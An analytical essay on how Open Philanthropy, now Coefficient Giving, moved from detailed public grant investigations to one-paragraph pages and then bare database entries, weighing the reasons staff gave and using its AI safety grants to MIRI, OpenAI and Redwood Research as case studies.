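# Open Philanthropy's move from detailed grant investigations to brief grant pages

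## What Open Philanthropy published about its grants, 2012 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation based in San Francisco. Its staff recommend grants where they think charitable money could do the most good, in fields including malaria, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of those grants. The organisation began in late 2011 as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public and publishes the evidence for each recommendation. According to *Open Philanthropy*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the partners called their venture GiveWell Labs until August 2014, when it became the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Introducing the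 Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), Good Ventures described the Project as only a brand, whose staff still belonged to one partner or the other. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019.

Holden Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the word "open" in the project's name meant both being open to many possible causes and being open about the work, with an emphasis on "transparency and information sharing". Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, which he left in April 2024.

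Openness matters a good deal in AI safety because one funder supplies so much of the money. The funding platform Manifund counted $409 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (last updated 1 November 2026). Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that it had directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and that its giving to technical AI safety research had risen from $46 million to $157 million in a year.

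### Before September 2016: a write-up for most grants

In its early years, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant. When staff decided to write little about a grant, they linked to a standing page explaining why Open Philanthropy sometimes did this. Open Philanthropy said that clear writing took staff time, and that in some cases staff could save that time without losing much. In other cases there was another obstacle, such as a grantee who felt uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy would want to share. Open Philanthropy also said it wanted to be able to make such choices without any one of them "standing out as extremely unusual".

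The same document gives the best short description of what a normal write-up was for. Staff found it valuable to lay out their thinking, including their "hopes for and reservations about" a grant, but even then they did not aim to be exhaustive.

The purpose of publishing this material was to let outsiders learn from a funder's decisions and criticise them, as Eliza Scheffler of GiveWell told Candid in *Transparency Chat*, an interview about a grant the Project had received from the Fund for Shared Insight. Staff also used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and write candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, the director of communications recalled in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). For example, Berger writes in his 2026 letter that when Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its farm animal work, it said publicly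 that he might lack the experience to succeed, since he was only a couple of years out of law school.

Early on, in a post first published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy wrote that a funder can hardly be open about its own performance without being open about someone else's, and that good organisations might therefore avoid working with it. Its staff had discussed this problem at length among themselves and with grantees.

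### The post of 16 September 2016

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He distinguished two ideas that he admitted staff had confused: that philanthropists should discuss their research, reasoning and mistakes in public, and that they should explain themselves so fully that anyone could follow and criticise every decision. He thought near-complete disclosure was right for GiveWell, which asks the public to act on its recommendations, but wrong for Open Philanthropy, where explaining grants had become more burdensome and brought in less useful criticism. He still wanted to share far more than other funders did. He wanted staff to use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested completeness, and to write "openness" and "information sharing" instead.

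Much of the older practice would continue. Karnofsky promised detailed write-ups of "many" grants, preferring those that best represented the organisation's thinking or that readers would find interesting. Most of the others would still have an entry in the public grants database, with the date, the amount, the recipient and a link to the relevant focus area, such as AI risk or farm animal welfare. The focus-area pages would give the basic reasons for working in a field and the strategy within it. Staff would keep publishing blog posts about large changes of mind, and annual reviews of the past year and plans for the next. They would also publish notes of conversations if the notes seemed useful and the other person agreed, though Karnofsky noted that program officers, the staff who lead grantmaking in a field, tended not to publish notes of talks with their close contacts.

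When a grant had no write-up, the public explanation covered the field instead of the grant. The database entry for an AI risk grant linked to Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding work on AI risk, but it did not explain why staff had chosen that recipient over another or what doubts they had about it.

Karnofsky also allowed for cases in which even a grant's date, amount and recipient would stay private for a time, though he expected these cases to be rare. Publishing these details might reveal tactics on a contested issue and help opponents anticipate the next move, carry a serious risk of misinterpretation where a proper explanation would take long to write, or expose Open Philanthropy to harassment. Staff would withhold them "until and unless" they had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant, so some details might never be published. Some grants fell outside the database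 altogether, for example where staff advised Good Ventures on an opportunity outside Open Philanthropy's focus areas.

In the post, Karnofsky called the specific actions that went with the new thinking "relatively minor" for the time being, and wrote that the thinking itself had shifted gradually over the previous few years. He ended the default of publishing a detailed account of each grant, but said that "many" grants would still have one, without giving a number or share. When staff updated the standing page on exceptions to match, they wrote that they intended to continue with "some". Neither statement set a minimum. Grant pages became shorter over the following years, and no later document from the organisation gives a date when a single paragraph became the usual length.

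### Who wrote the pages, and which grants had none

One change that Karnofsky reported in 2016 was in who wrote the grant pages. Previously, a program officer wrote one document that both recommended the grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. By September 2016, program officers wrote only for colleagues, and other staff wrote the public version. Open Philanthropy disclosed this on some pages. On the page for a $100,000 grant to the research group AI Impacts, it wrote that the grant investigator had reviewed the page but had not written it. Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records, reproduces that page.

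In a later account, from 2023 or after, Open Philanthropy described its settled routine for publishing grant pages. After colleagues approved a grant, staff considered whether to publish a page for it. If they decided to, the communications team drafted language on what the grant was and why Open Philanthropy had made it. The grant investigator then approved the draft, sometimes after edits, and could choose to send it to the grantee, who might suggest corrections. Open Philanthropy then published the page, though this could wait for a grantee's press release or for staff to work through a backlog. Staff sometimes put similar grants on one page, as they did with fellowships for university organizers.

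The communications team's brief still included the reason for the grant but did not mention reservations, which the pre-2016 document had included alongside the hopes for the grant. A team that had not investigated the grant would also have had to learn of any doubts from the investigator or from the unpublished internal write-up, in which the investigator argues for the grant.

Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants under this process and gave three main grounds for leaving one out:

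- **Safety.** Some grantees lived in countries whose governments had a history of targeting people who run charitable projects.
- **Impact.** Some worked on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare.
- **Privacy.** Some asked Open Philanthropy not to publish.

The concern about opponents was also among the reasons Karnofsky gave in 2016. His other two reasons, misinterpretation and harassment, were mainly about protecting Open Philanthropy itself, while the later concerns about safety and privacy are about protecting the grantee. The remedy also changed, from delaying publication of a grant's basic facts to leaving the grant unpublished.

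In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individuals who received grants, though the pages for those grants would still give the amount and focus area. It removed names from some older pages too, so the current text of an old page may not be what staff first published.

### Database entries since mid-2025

The brief pages ended in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving's current policy page, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, states that from 2012 through mid-2025 staff produced a page for most grants "with a brief summary of the grantee's work". It gives no reason for stopping. Its description also oversimplifies the years before September 2016, when the organisation described in-depth write-ups as its usual practice. The policy page does not mention that earlier practice.

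Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving a few months later. In her essay of 18 November 2025, the director of communications explained that the 2014 name had signalled both openness to many causes and unusual transparency. As the organisation grew, she wrote, "that kind of radical transparency didn’t scale well". Coefficient Giving still prioritised openness and sharing its reasoning, she added, but no longer as "the centerpiece of our identity". Her examples of what had not scaled were the conversation notes and the remarks on new hires. She did not mention grant pages, so the essay is evidence of a general attitude and only indirectly explains why the summaries stopped. The organisation changed its name mainly because it now worked with many donors and outsiders still thought it was the same as Good Ventures.

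By then Open Philanthropy was also using "openness" in a wider sense internally. Its statement of operating values had defined the word as constantly seeking, incorporating and sharing new information, and much of the definition was about frank feedback among colleagues. Karnofsky had wanted to use the word "transparency" less, but it is back in the current policy, where Coefficient Giving writes of balancing its "commitment to transparency" with the needs of grantees.

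Open Philanthropy's central database listed each grant's title, organisation name, focus area, amount and date. One entry from 2025 is titled "London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)", with the focus area Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building and an amount of $1,647,005. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and gave each fund its own list of grants. Manifund has filtered these lists by year, added up the amounts and looked for particular recipients, so current entries include at least a recipient, an amount and a date. The fund that lists a grant roughly replaces the old focus area.

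Coefficient Giving's documents differ slightly on what it publishes. *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, an undated guide for grantees, still states that by default the website outlines the purpose of every grant and the rationale for funding it, and that a grantee may ask to see a draft of "the page". That description matches the earlier grant pages and probably dates from that period. On its policy page, Coefficient Giving promises to cover the "vast majority" of grants, but in its privacy policy it commits only to "many", perhaps just out of legal caution.

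The lists also lag behind the grants. Coefficient Giving typically adds an entry within a few months of a grant, or later if the grantee wants to announce it first. On 1 November 2026, Manifund could not find entries for a $160 million grant to Resolution that Coefficient Giving had announced in July, or a grant of more than $70 million over two years to the AI safety group Redwood Research that it had named in September. A lag of a few months would account for both, and Manifund has seen older grants added with earlier dates. The number of entries also may not match the number of grants. Manifund counted 189 entries for 2025 in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, but Berger reported more than 200 grants in technical AI safety alone. Coefficient Giving groups some similar grants under one entry, which may explain the difference.

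Staff still publish a good deal, mostly about programmes and problems. In its 2026 newsletters, Coefficient Giving pointed readers to Berger's letter, a new Substack with staff essays, a short investigation of antimicrobial resistance, and its yearly post on what its global health grantees had accomplished. In a post about a whole funding round, two staff members explained how a call for proposals on careers had led them to award about $13 million to 28 organisations.

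The old summaries are still available through a link on the current policy page. The longer write-ups from before 2016 can be harder to find. For a $300,000 grant of April 2015, Longterm Wiki's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* has no text from the grant page, only the address of a copy at the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. Berger also had to rely on the Internet Archive when he wanted to show readers of his 2026 letter a footnote he had written years before. He linked to a September 2017 copy of the footnote's source, the public write-up of a first grant to a Californian housing group.

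## The reasons staff gave for writing less

Coefficient Giving has not said why it stopped producing grant summaries in 2025, so the fullest explanations are older. Karnofsky gave his reasons in the September 2016 post and in an essay the following February. Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal welfare programme, gave his in May 2024, when grant pages were already usually a single paragraph.

Staff had known for years that publishing took a lot of work. In a 2014 post on why transparency is hard for funders, Open Philanthropy wrote that much of its content took weeks or months to go from draft to publication. Staff asked the organisations they wrote about for comments and sometimes negotiated the wording at length. For most public pages, a colleague who had not worked on the page also checked it statement by statement. Staff still thought the benefits outweighed this work, though they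 promised to reconsider if they came to believe they could do more good by caring less about transparency. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, published in February 2016, Helen Toner, who then managed the grantmaking process, still judged the net benefits to be high.

### Complicated grants

Karnofsky's first reason in September 2016 was that Open Philanthropy had taken on work that was hard to justify in public. Its program officers and advisers had learned a great deal from long conversations with experts, and more and more of their reasons for what they believed were hard to explain efficiently to a stranger. His example was AI. Earlier that year he had written two blog posts on why working on risks from advanced AI was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. The posts took him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people, and he thought they gave only a broad outline of the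 case.

Karnofsky spent the 70 hours on posts that made the case for a whole field, the kind of writing he promised to continue. Once those posts existed, a page about an AI grant could link to them and discuss only the recipient. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a grant page takes, and he gave no estimate for writing up a single grant.

Open Philanthropy's process for approving grants is better evidence for his view. In a March 2017 update, Toner described a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without meeting either standard, subject to some basic checks. Program officers therefore did not have to persuade senior colleagues of every grant, and a general reader would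 have been harder to persuade. But a detailed write-up did not have to persuade anyone. Staff had valued these pages for laying out their hopes and reservations, and they could do that even for a grant that rested largely on one person's judgement.

Open Philanthropy also had far more grantmaking to explain. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it had recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015, while the team grew little. Staff had fallen behind on publishing once before, but by April 2016 they were fairly consistently publishing write-ups a few months after recommending the grants, according to *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Karnofsky did not mention the growth in grantmaking among his reasons in September, but it may have mattered as much as the complexity.

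### Feedback from outsiders

Karnofsky also thought that public explanations brought in little useful criticism, because staff could not make their full case to a general audience. They relied instead on people who already knew the field.

Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he and his colleagues had published their reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, first at GiveWell. He was "hard-pressed" to think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed their views. He said the valuable criticism came from a fairly small group who followed the work closely and usually knew staff outside public discussion. He compared this to academia, where researchers seldom change their minds because of someone unfamiliar with their field. In 2007 he had taken the opposite view, calling it "mind-blowing arrogance"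 for large foundations to keep their reasoning confidential.

He recognised that a sceptic could explain his change of mind more simply: he had valued public discussion as an outsider who needed information, and valued it less once he could get the information privately. He thought this explained part of the change, but less of it than the reasons he had given.

A reader commenting on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* pointed out a problem with how Karnofsky counted the benefits of public writing. People may read the public material, then contact staff and become insiders. Their later advice would count as private feedback, even though public writing had attracted them. Karnofsky agreed that this had happened in some cases. He thought it was a reason to share enough to interest such people, which takes much less than explaining every decision.

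He was also mostly weighing benefits to Open Philanthropy itself. Several readers replied that its published work had saved them time, and one said it had saved them months. However, those who named particular material mostly cited research reports and notes of conversations with experts, so their replies are weak evidence for the value of detailed grant pages.

### Risks in contested fields

Some of Karnofsky's concerns about publicity applied to AI. He expected some people to see Open Philanthropy as anti-technology and alarmist, and others to see it as technology-obsessed and overconfident. Either impression could make it harder to hire, find partners and get advice from the experts whose criticism he valued most. He thought staff had largely managed these risks so far by putting significant time and care into what they published. His concern about tipping off opponents applied mainly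 to policy work.

Vipul Naik, commenting on the 2017 essay, objected that Karnofsky had given no examples of actual harm. Karnofsky replied, "We have incurred few costs from public discourse", and said staff were trying to avoid risks they perceived. This is reasonable, since successful caution leaves little harm to cite, but it means the argument rested on a prediction of harm.

The risk also varied widely between grants. It is a good reason to say little about a lobbying campaign, but a much weaker reason to shorten the page for every university research grant. Controversy could even lead staff to write more. According to Toner, by March 2017 they were more likely to write in detail about grants that were larger, that they expected to be more controversial, or that would interest their readers.

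### Separate internal and public write-ups

Karnofsky's remaining reason was that Open Philanthropy had separated its internal write-ups from its public ones. When one document served both purposes, a program officer would have had to do most of the work on it even if Open Philanthropy had published nothing. Writing also improved the decision. In its 2014 post, Open Philanthropy described much of its time on public writing as "refining and checking our thinking". Publication added the work of editing, checking and reaching agreement with the grantee.

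After the split, program officers had more time for their main job, and Karnofsky thought the organisation had become more efficient overall. Staff now used the internal write-up to record and test the case for the grant. A second person drafted the public one and had to learn about the grant first. This was all extra work that only the benefit to outside readers could justify. Karnofsky had already concluded that those readers gave little useful feedback, which made the work harder to justify.

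Writing the public page also became much less likely to influence the decision. In 2014, staff often tried to agree on an initial write-up with the grantee before going ahead, and grantees often corrected them on key points. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a later routine in which drafting began only after colleagues had approved the grant, so a grantee's corrections came too late to affect the decision.

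This is the most convincing of Karnofsky's reasons, since it identifies a specific change that made each public page more expensive.

But Open Philanthropy chose to make that change, so it created part of the extra work itself. Shortening the pages removed only some of the work, because even a one-paragraph page went through the same drafting and approval. A database entry avoids nearly all of this, which may help explain the change in 2025.

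Staff still write detailed cases for grants internally. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how this works:

1. In many cases, the investigator first sends a short write-up to senior colleagues, to check that the idea is worth pursuing.
2. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time.
3. The investigator submits a more detailed write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who discuss it and often decide within one to two weeks.

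More than 99.5% of the grants that pass this last step have received funding, so for most grants the real decision is based on the internal write-up. However, certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval process.

After a grant, the investigator commonly asks for an update every six months. Davis (2018) recalled in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that staff had assumed they would also publish an in-depth review of each grant's performance, but later developed a different approach.

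For most grants, someone has already written down the reasoning. The dispute is over the work of preparing it for publication, which means removing what the grantee said in confidence, checking the claims and agreeing on the wording.

### Bollard's exchange with Grilo

Bollard discussed these drawbacks as a programme head in *AMA* (Tremlett and Bollard, 2024), where EA Forum readers could ask him anything about his work. On 1 May, Vasco Grilo, a donor who writes on the forum, asked whether animal welfare grants should have write-ups longer than one paragraph. He wanted Bollard to share the cost-effectiveness analyses that Bollard's team seemed to be doing. He noted that large grants in every field had one-paragraph write-ups, and wondered whether the head of one field would be free to share more.

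Bollard replied on 8 May that this was "a fair criticism", but he thought the drawbacks of longer write-ups outweighed the benefits for now. He said staff would have to spend time writing them and agreeing on acceptable language with the grantee. Groups would be less willing to share confidential information if they knew it would end up online. People might also take the analysis out of context, for example by making confident statements based on rough cost-effectiveness estimates. He thought few people would read the write-ups, and most who did could not move much funding or change an organisation's decisions. He invited Grilo to argue the other side.

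Grilo suggested publishing the grantees' applications instead. To save time, the public version would be the same as the private one by default, but grantees could remove or anonymise parts of it. Manifund already did this.

Bollard answered that Open Philanthropy used to share applications by default, with the grantees' permission. In his experience, this significantly limited what grantees were willing to put in them, or forced them to write a second application just for sharing. He had also been frustrated by how often people took the applications out of context. The meat industry, he said, had used the Guardian's proposal for a series on factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only wanted the money.

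His point about candour is the strongest, because he had seen the effect himself. Grilo's option of removing sensitive parts would not fully solve the problem, since a grantee who edits an application for the public is already producing a second version. Candour is a weaker objection to a longer page written by Open Philanthropy, because its staff could leave out confidential details.

The Guardian case is less persuasive. The newspaper's proposal, *Animals Farmed* (2017), led to a grant of $886,600 over two years. In Open Philanthropy's *Journalism on Factory Farming and Farm Animal Cruelty* (2017), staff listed the proposal as a source and stated that Open Philanthropy would have no editorial control. The American pork industry did then use the proposal, in an undated article from the industry body NPPC, *PLAY TO GET PAID*. The article accurately quoted the proposal's front page, which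 described the subject as "modern factory farming and animal cruelty", and accused the newspaper of taking nearly a million dollars to trash American farmers. It did not use a more damaging line from further into the proposal, where the Guardian had written that cruelty ran through the whole of modern animal farming.

An animal scientist made a similar attack in a UC Davis (2019) blog post without quoting the proposal. The scientist objected to the size of the grant, the funder's views on farming and Bollard's previous job at the Humane Society of the United States, but accepted that the Guardian disclosed the funding on every story. The published application gave critics a useful phrase, but they could have made most of their case without it, since even a bare database entry would have shown the amount and the recipient.

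Bollard presented the low readership as his own impression, and there appear to be no published figures for Open Philanthropy's grant pages to confirm it. GiveWell reports trends in its own web traffic each year, but these are weak evidence about another organisation's pages. The closest figure is in the comments on an earlier post by Grilo (2024), *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, where Linch, who worked at the grantmaker EA Funds, estimated that his posts about its work got 1,000 to 5,000 views each. Those posts were on a busy forum, so readers were more likely to come across them than a page in a grants database.

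A small readership could still be valuable if it included people with money to give. In the same thread, Bollard estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about half to two thirds of the funding for evidence-based or effective-altruist farm animal advocacy. He said more major funders would be very valuable and that he spent a chunk of his time trying to bring them in. Detailed write-ups might help to persuade them, though staff can also brief a serious donor privately. Karnofsky's 2016 policy explicitly allowed staff to share more with people they trusted.

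### Why both men set GiveWell apart

Grilo also asked whether the same reasoning meant that GiveWell should share much less about its grants. Bollard was not sure, but thought GiveWell was in a very different position because it aimed to influence individual donors through rigorous analysis. He added that he would probably think longer write-ups were worth doing if they could improve the donations of many individual donors.

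Karnofsky had made a similar distinction in 2016, noting that GiveWell offers its transparency as a reason to follow its recommendations. GiveWell also looks for charities it can justify recommending with public, verifiable information. Open Philanthropy had dropped that requirement so it could consider riskier grants with larger possible benefits. It also did not need to convince the public before Good Ventures would fund a grant. A GiveWell report helps raise money for a charity, while Open Philanthropy's pages usually described grants it had already decided to make.

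This is a good reason for Open Philanthropy to publish less than GiveWell, but a few paragraphs on the case for a grant and the main doubts about it would still be far shorter than a GiveWell report. The difference between the two organisations has also narrowed since Bollard wrote, because Coefficient Giving now invites outside donors to join its funds. By his test, longer write-ups would be more worthwhile if many of those donors relied on public information to decide where to give.

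## What the AI safety grant pages show

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grant pages range from about 50 words to several thousand, and the pages for one recipient, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cover most of that range. MIRI is a nonprofit, founded in 2000, that researches the mathematics and computer science of making advanced AI safe. Between 2016 and 2020 it received four general support grants, which fund its work as a whole.

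| Year | Grant | Approximate length of main text |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 4,000 words |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 450 words |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 115 words |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 90 words |

The lengths exclude standard lines such as the investigator's name, and the 2016 figure is a rough estimate. The 2019 amount includes money that staff added that November.

### The 2016 investigation of MIRI

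Open Philanthropy said its 2016 page was long because staff and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and staff expected donors to want a frank assessment. So staff already treated a long page as something to justify.

Open Philanthropy began by asking MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, preferably by newer researchers, to judge what an extra hire might contribute. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Christiano and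 Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard the unpublished result in person and reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. He, Karnofsky, the advisors and Nick Beckstead, the main investigator, then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on Agent Foundations, its main research programme, and that the programme had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. They called their view of its potential "particularly tentative". Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. Staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

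Staff also gave reasons they might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to judge such unusual research, and Christiano, who had thought about the relevant questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research.

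Open Philanthropy's staff considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, and thought they could make a case for any annual amount from zero to that figure. They chose $500,000 as the best way to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. Their reasons for supporting MIRI included its early work in drawing attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values, the chance that they had misjudged its research, and the time MIRI's staff had given to the review. One of their reservations was that MIRI communicated undiplomatically, which they believed had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

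Even at this length, staff left out the details of their case against Agent Foundations and said they planned to add them later. Dewey published his own reasoning elsewhere in 2017 and estimated a roughly 10% chance that this kind of research would be very helpful. Staff did release the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it told its supporters that the reviews were generally negative, accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable and linked to replies. It thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers, which had led directly to a more significant result called logical induction.

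### The three renewals

Logical induction then helped MIRI win a larger grant. Open Philanthropy staff had expected to renew their support at about the same level, but they raised it to $1.25 million a year for three years. The grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, gives the award date as October 2017.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Staff had previously found no one with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, they had made several more AI grants since 2016, so they worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. They added that they would not normally make such a grant based on one review, and that their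 advisors' opinions, on balance, still left them sceptical of MIRI's research.

The page covers all of this in about 450 words. A reader who doubted that one anonymous review justified multiplying the annual grant by two and a half would have had the facts to argue the point. Of the four MIRI pages, this one is the best evidence that an explanation can be both short and useful.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains much less. According to the page, staff saw the basic pros and cons much as they had in "past writeups", and the "aggregated judgments" of a committee determined the amount. Open Philanthropy used the same wording in 2020. Both pages list the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant investigator and link to a description of how it worked.

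Staff may have had less to explain in these cases, since an amount that combines several people's judgements need not have a single rationale. But they could still have given the range of the members' figures or said what the members mainly disagreed about.

In 2016, staff expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. They thought they would probably renew support then only if they saw a stronger case for its research, impressive results from its newer machine learning programme or some other new benefit. On the 2019 and 2020 pages, they did not mention a reassessment or say which of these they had seen. They also did not state in the main text of the 2020 page how many years the $7.7 million was meant to cover, so readers cannot tell from that text whether annual support had risen.

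The drop from 4,000 words to 90 makes the change in Open Philanthropy's practice look larger than it was. The 90-word page is for a renewal, so it can refer readers to the 2016 investigation instead of repeating MIRI's history. That investigation was also unusually thorough.

### First grants to other organisations

First grants make a fairer comparison because their pages can't rely on earlier ones. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, invited research proposals on keeping AI safe and beneficial, as part of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund all the proposals its review panel thought strongest. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), is roughly 4,000 words long, including notes.

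Much of that length covers things that could have embarrassed someone. Staff wrote that the first round had fewer very strong proposals than the institute's estimate had implied. They attributed this kind of problem to the institute's conflicting roles, as it was advising Open Philanthropy on the proposals while also asking it for money. They thought some strong applicants might have dropped out because the likely grants were too small to justify the work of applying. They also admitted that they had failed to tell the institute how much time they expected to have to review its press release.

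Staff also disclosed personal ties. Two of the proposals came from MIRI, whose executive director shared a house with Toner and another analyst. Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former coworker of one of the people running the competition. These ties matter for judging whether the decision was impartial, and an outsider would have had trouble discovering them.

In March 2017, six months after Karnofsky ended the default of detailed write-ups, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger first grant, of $30 million over three years, to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote about it at length "largely because of its size and unusual structure". Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another member. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, on the funder's own site, lists the purpose only as general support. The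 detailed page also said that staff planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. Outsiders knew to ask about a review only because staff had written down this plan, and at least one reader later looked for a published review and found none.

Redwood Research received four grants totalling $9,420,000 in 2021. Open Philanthropy covered them in three sentences, about 50 words. The sentences give the total, describe Redwood as a new institution working on AI alignment to reduce catastrophic risks, and name the focus area. They don't explain what staff had examined, why they chose that sum or why they made four grants instead of one. They also don't mention personal ties, so a reader cannot tell whether there were none or staff had stopped listing them.

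The comparison is imperfect because staff had worked closely with the Future of Life Institute for months and had more to report, while Redwood had little past work to review. But a short record is also a reason for staff to explain why they funded a group. They did so for MIRI in 2017 in about 450 words, and the Redwood grants were worth more than twice as much.

Open Philanthropy published less justification for its Redwood grants than for its MIRI grants, where a brief renewal page at least referred to a published case for the grant. In 2022 it recommended a further $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months, with a one-sentence description of Redwood and a note that the grant followed the 2021 support. In 2023 it used almost identical wording for another $5.3 million and referred readers to the 2022 grant. These references lead back to the three sentences from 2021. The three pages cover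 about $25.4 million in roughly 150 words, and none contains a reason for choosing Redwood over another group.

Open Philanthropy still wrote at length about an exceptional AI grant in March 2017, but by 2021 it could recommend over $9 million to a new organisation without publishing its reasons on the grant page. These examples are too few to show when the change happened or whether every AI safety page changed in the same way.

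### Grilo's count across all programmes

For a broader sample, Grilo looked at the largest grant in each of the 30 areas under which Open Philanthropy's website listed its grants as of 17 February 2024. These grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars. The main text of their pages averaged 2.5 paragraphs, and 23 of the 30 had a single paragraph.

He counted only text specific to the grant, leaving out headings and stock lines such as the investigator's name, a note that the grantee had reviewed the page, or a link to earlier support. He counted a bulleted list as one paragraph, whatever its length.

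The pages varied widely in length. A mean of 2.5 paragraphs across 30 pages gives 75 paragraphs. If 23 pages had one each, the other seven had 52 between them, an average of more than seven. The typical page for a very large grant therefore had one paragraph, while a few grants still had something closer to a detailed write-up.

Grilo looked at the largest grants, which probably makes his finding stronger. According to Toner, staff tended to write more about larger grants, so pages for smaller ones were probably as short or shorter on average. But the largest grant in an area may also be a renewal, or may go to a group whose work Open Philanthropy had discussed elsewhere. Grilo did not separate these cases, and he did not count linked reports or blog posts.

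Paragraph counts are also a poor measure of content. Under Grilo's rules, the 2020 MIRI page would probably score two and the 2021 Redwood page one, though neither contains much reasoning of its own. The 2017 MIRI page would score about five, because the two long bullet points that contain most of its explanation count as a single paragraph. Grilo also took all his pages from the website on one day in early 2024, whatever year the grants were made, so his figures describe the website at that time and cannot show a decline.

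### Grants missing from the public lists

Since the summaries ended in 2025, the main thing left to measure is how many grants are listed. By mid-2026, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, totaling about $400 million, counting its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and its GCR Opportunities Fund. Manifund's figure from November 2025 was almost the same, at $409 million, so Coefficient Giving seems to have added few 2025 grants after that.

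Nobody outside the organisation knows how much AI safety money is missing from these lists. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion total for 2025 covers every cause, so it can't be used to work out the missing amount. The promise to publish the "vast majority" of grants is about the number of grants, so a few large unpublished ones could still add up to a lot of money.

In November 2025, MHR, an EA Forum user, wrote that the database "may currently be missing as much as half" of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity as well as AI. MHR inferred the figure from another forum thread rather than counting grants, and gave it in a comment on a post that added up funding by effective altruist donors. The post's author then revised the totals for 2024 and 2025 to allow for grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published and grants that it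 never would.

Grants are usually published after a lag, so the November lists would have lacked many of that autumn's grants in any case. MHR's figure is therefore an upper estimate of what was missing at that moment, and it does not show that half of the year's spending stayed unpublished.

With two months of 2024 left, the database listed about $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year, which an Open Philanthropy staff member called a modest underestimate. Coefficient Giving later put the full-year total at $46 million. Some of the $18 million gap was money that staff had not yet granted at the time of the first figure, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much the database was missing.

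Some gaps are in outsiders' copies of the data. In another comment, MHR pointed out that a third-party database showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the organisation's own list for its farm animal fund included newer ones.

Explaining each of the technical AI safety team's 200 or so grants from 2025 at the length of the 2017 MIRI page would take about 90,000 words, the length of a book. The team did publish a detailed call for proposals that set out the research directions it wanted to fund, and Coefficient Giving changed its approval process for that call so that staff could move faster. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of research the team wanted in 2025, but usually not why it chose a particular applicant.

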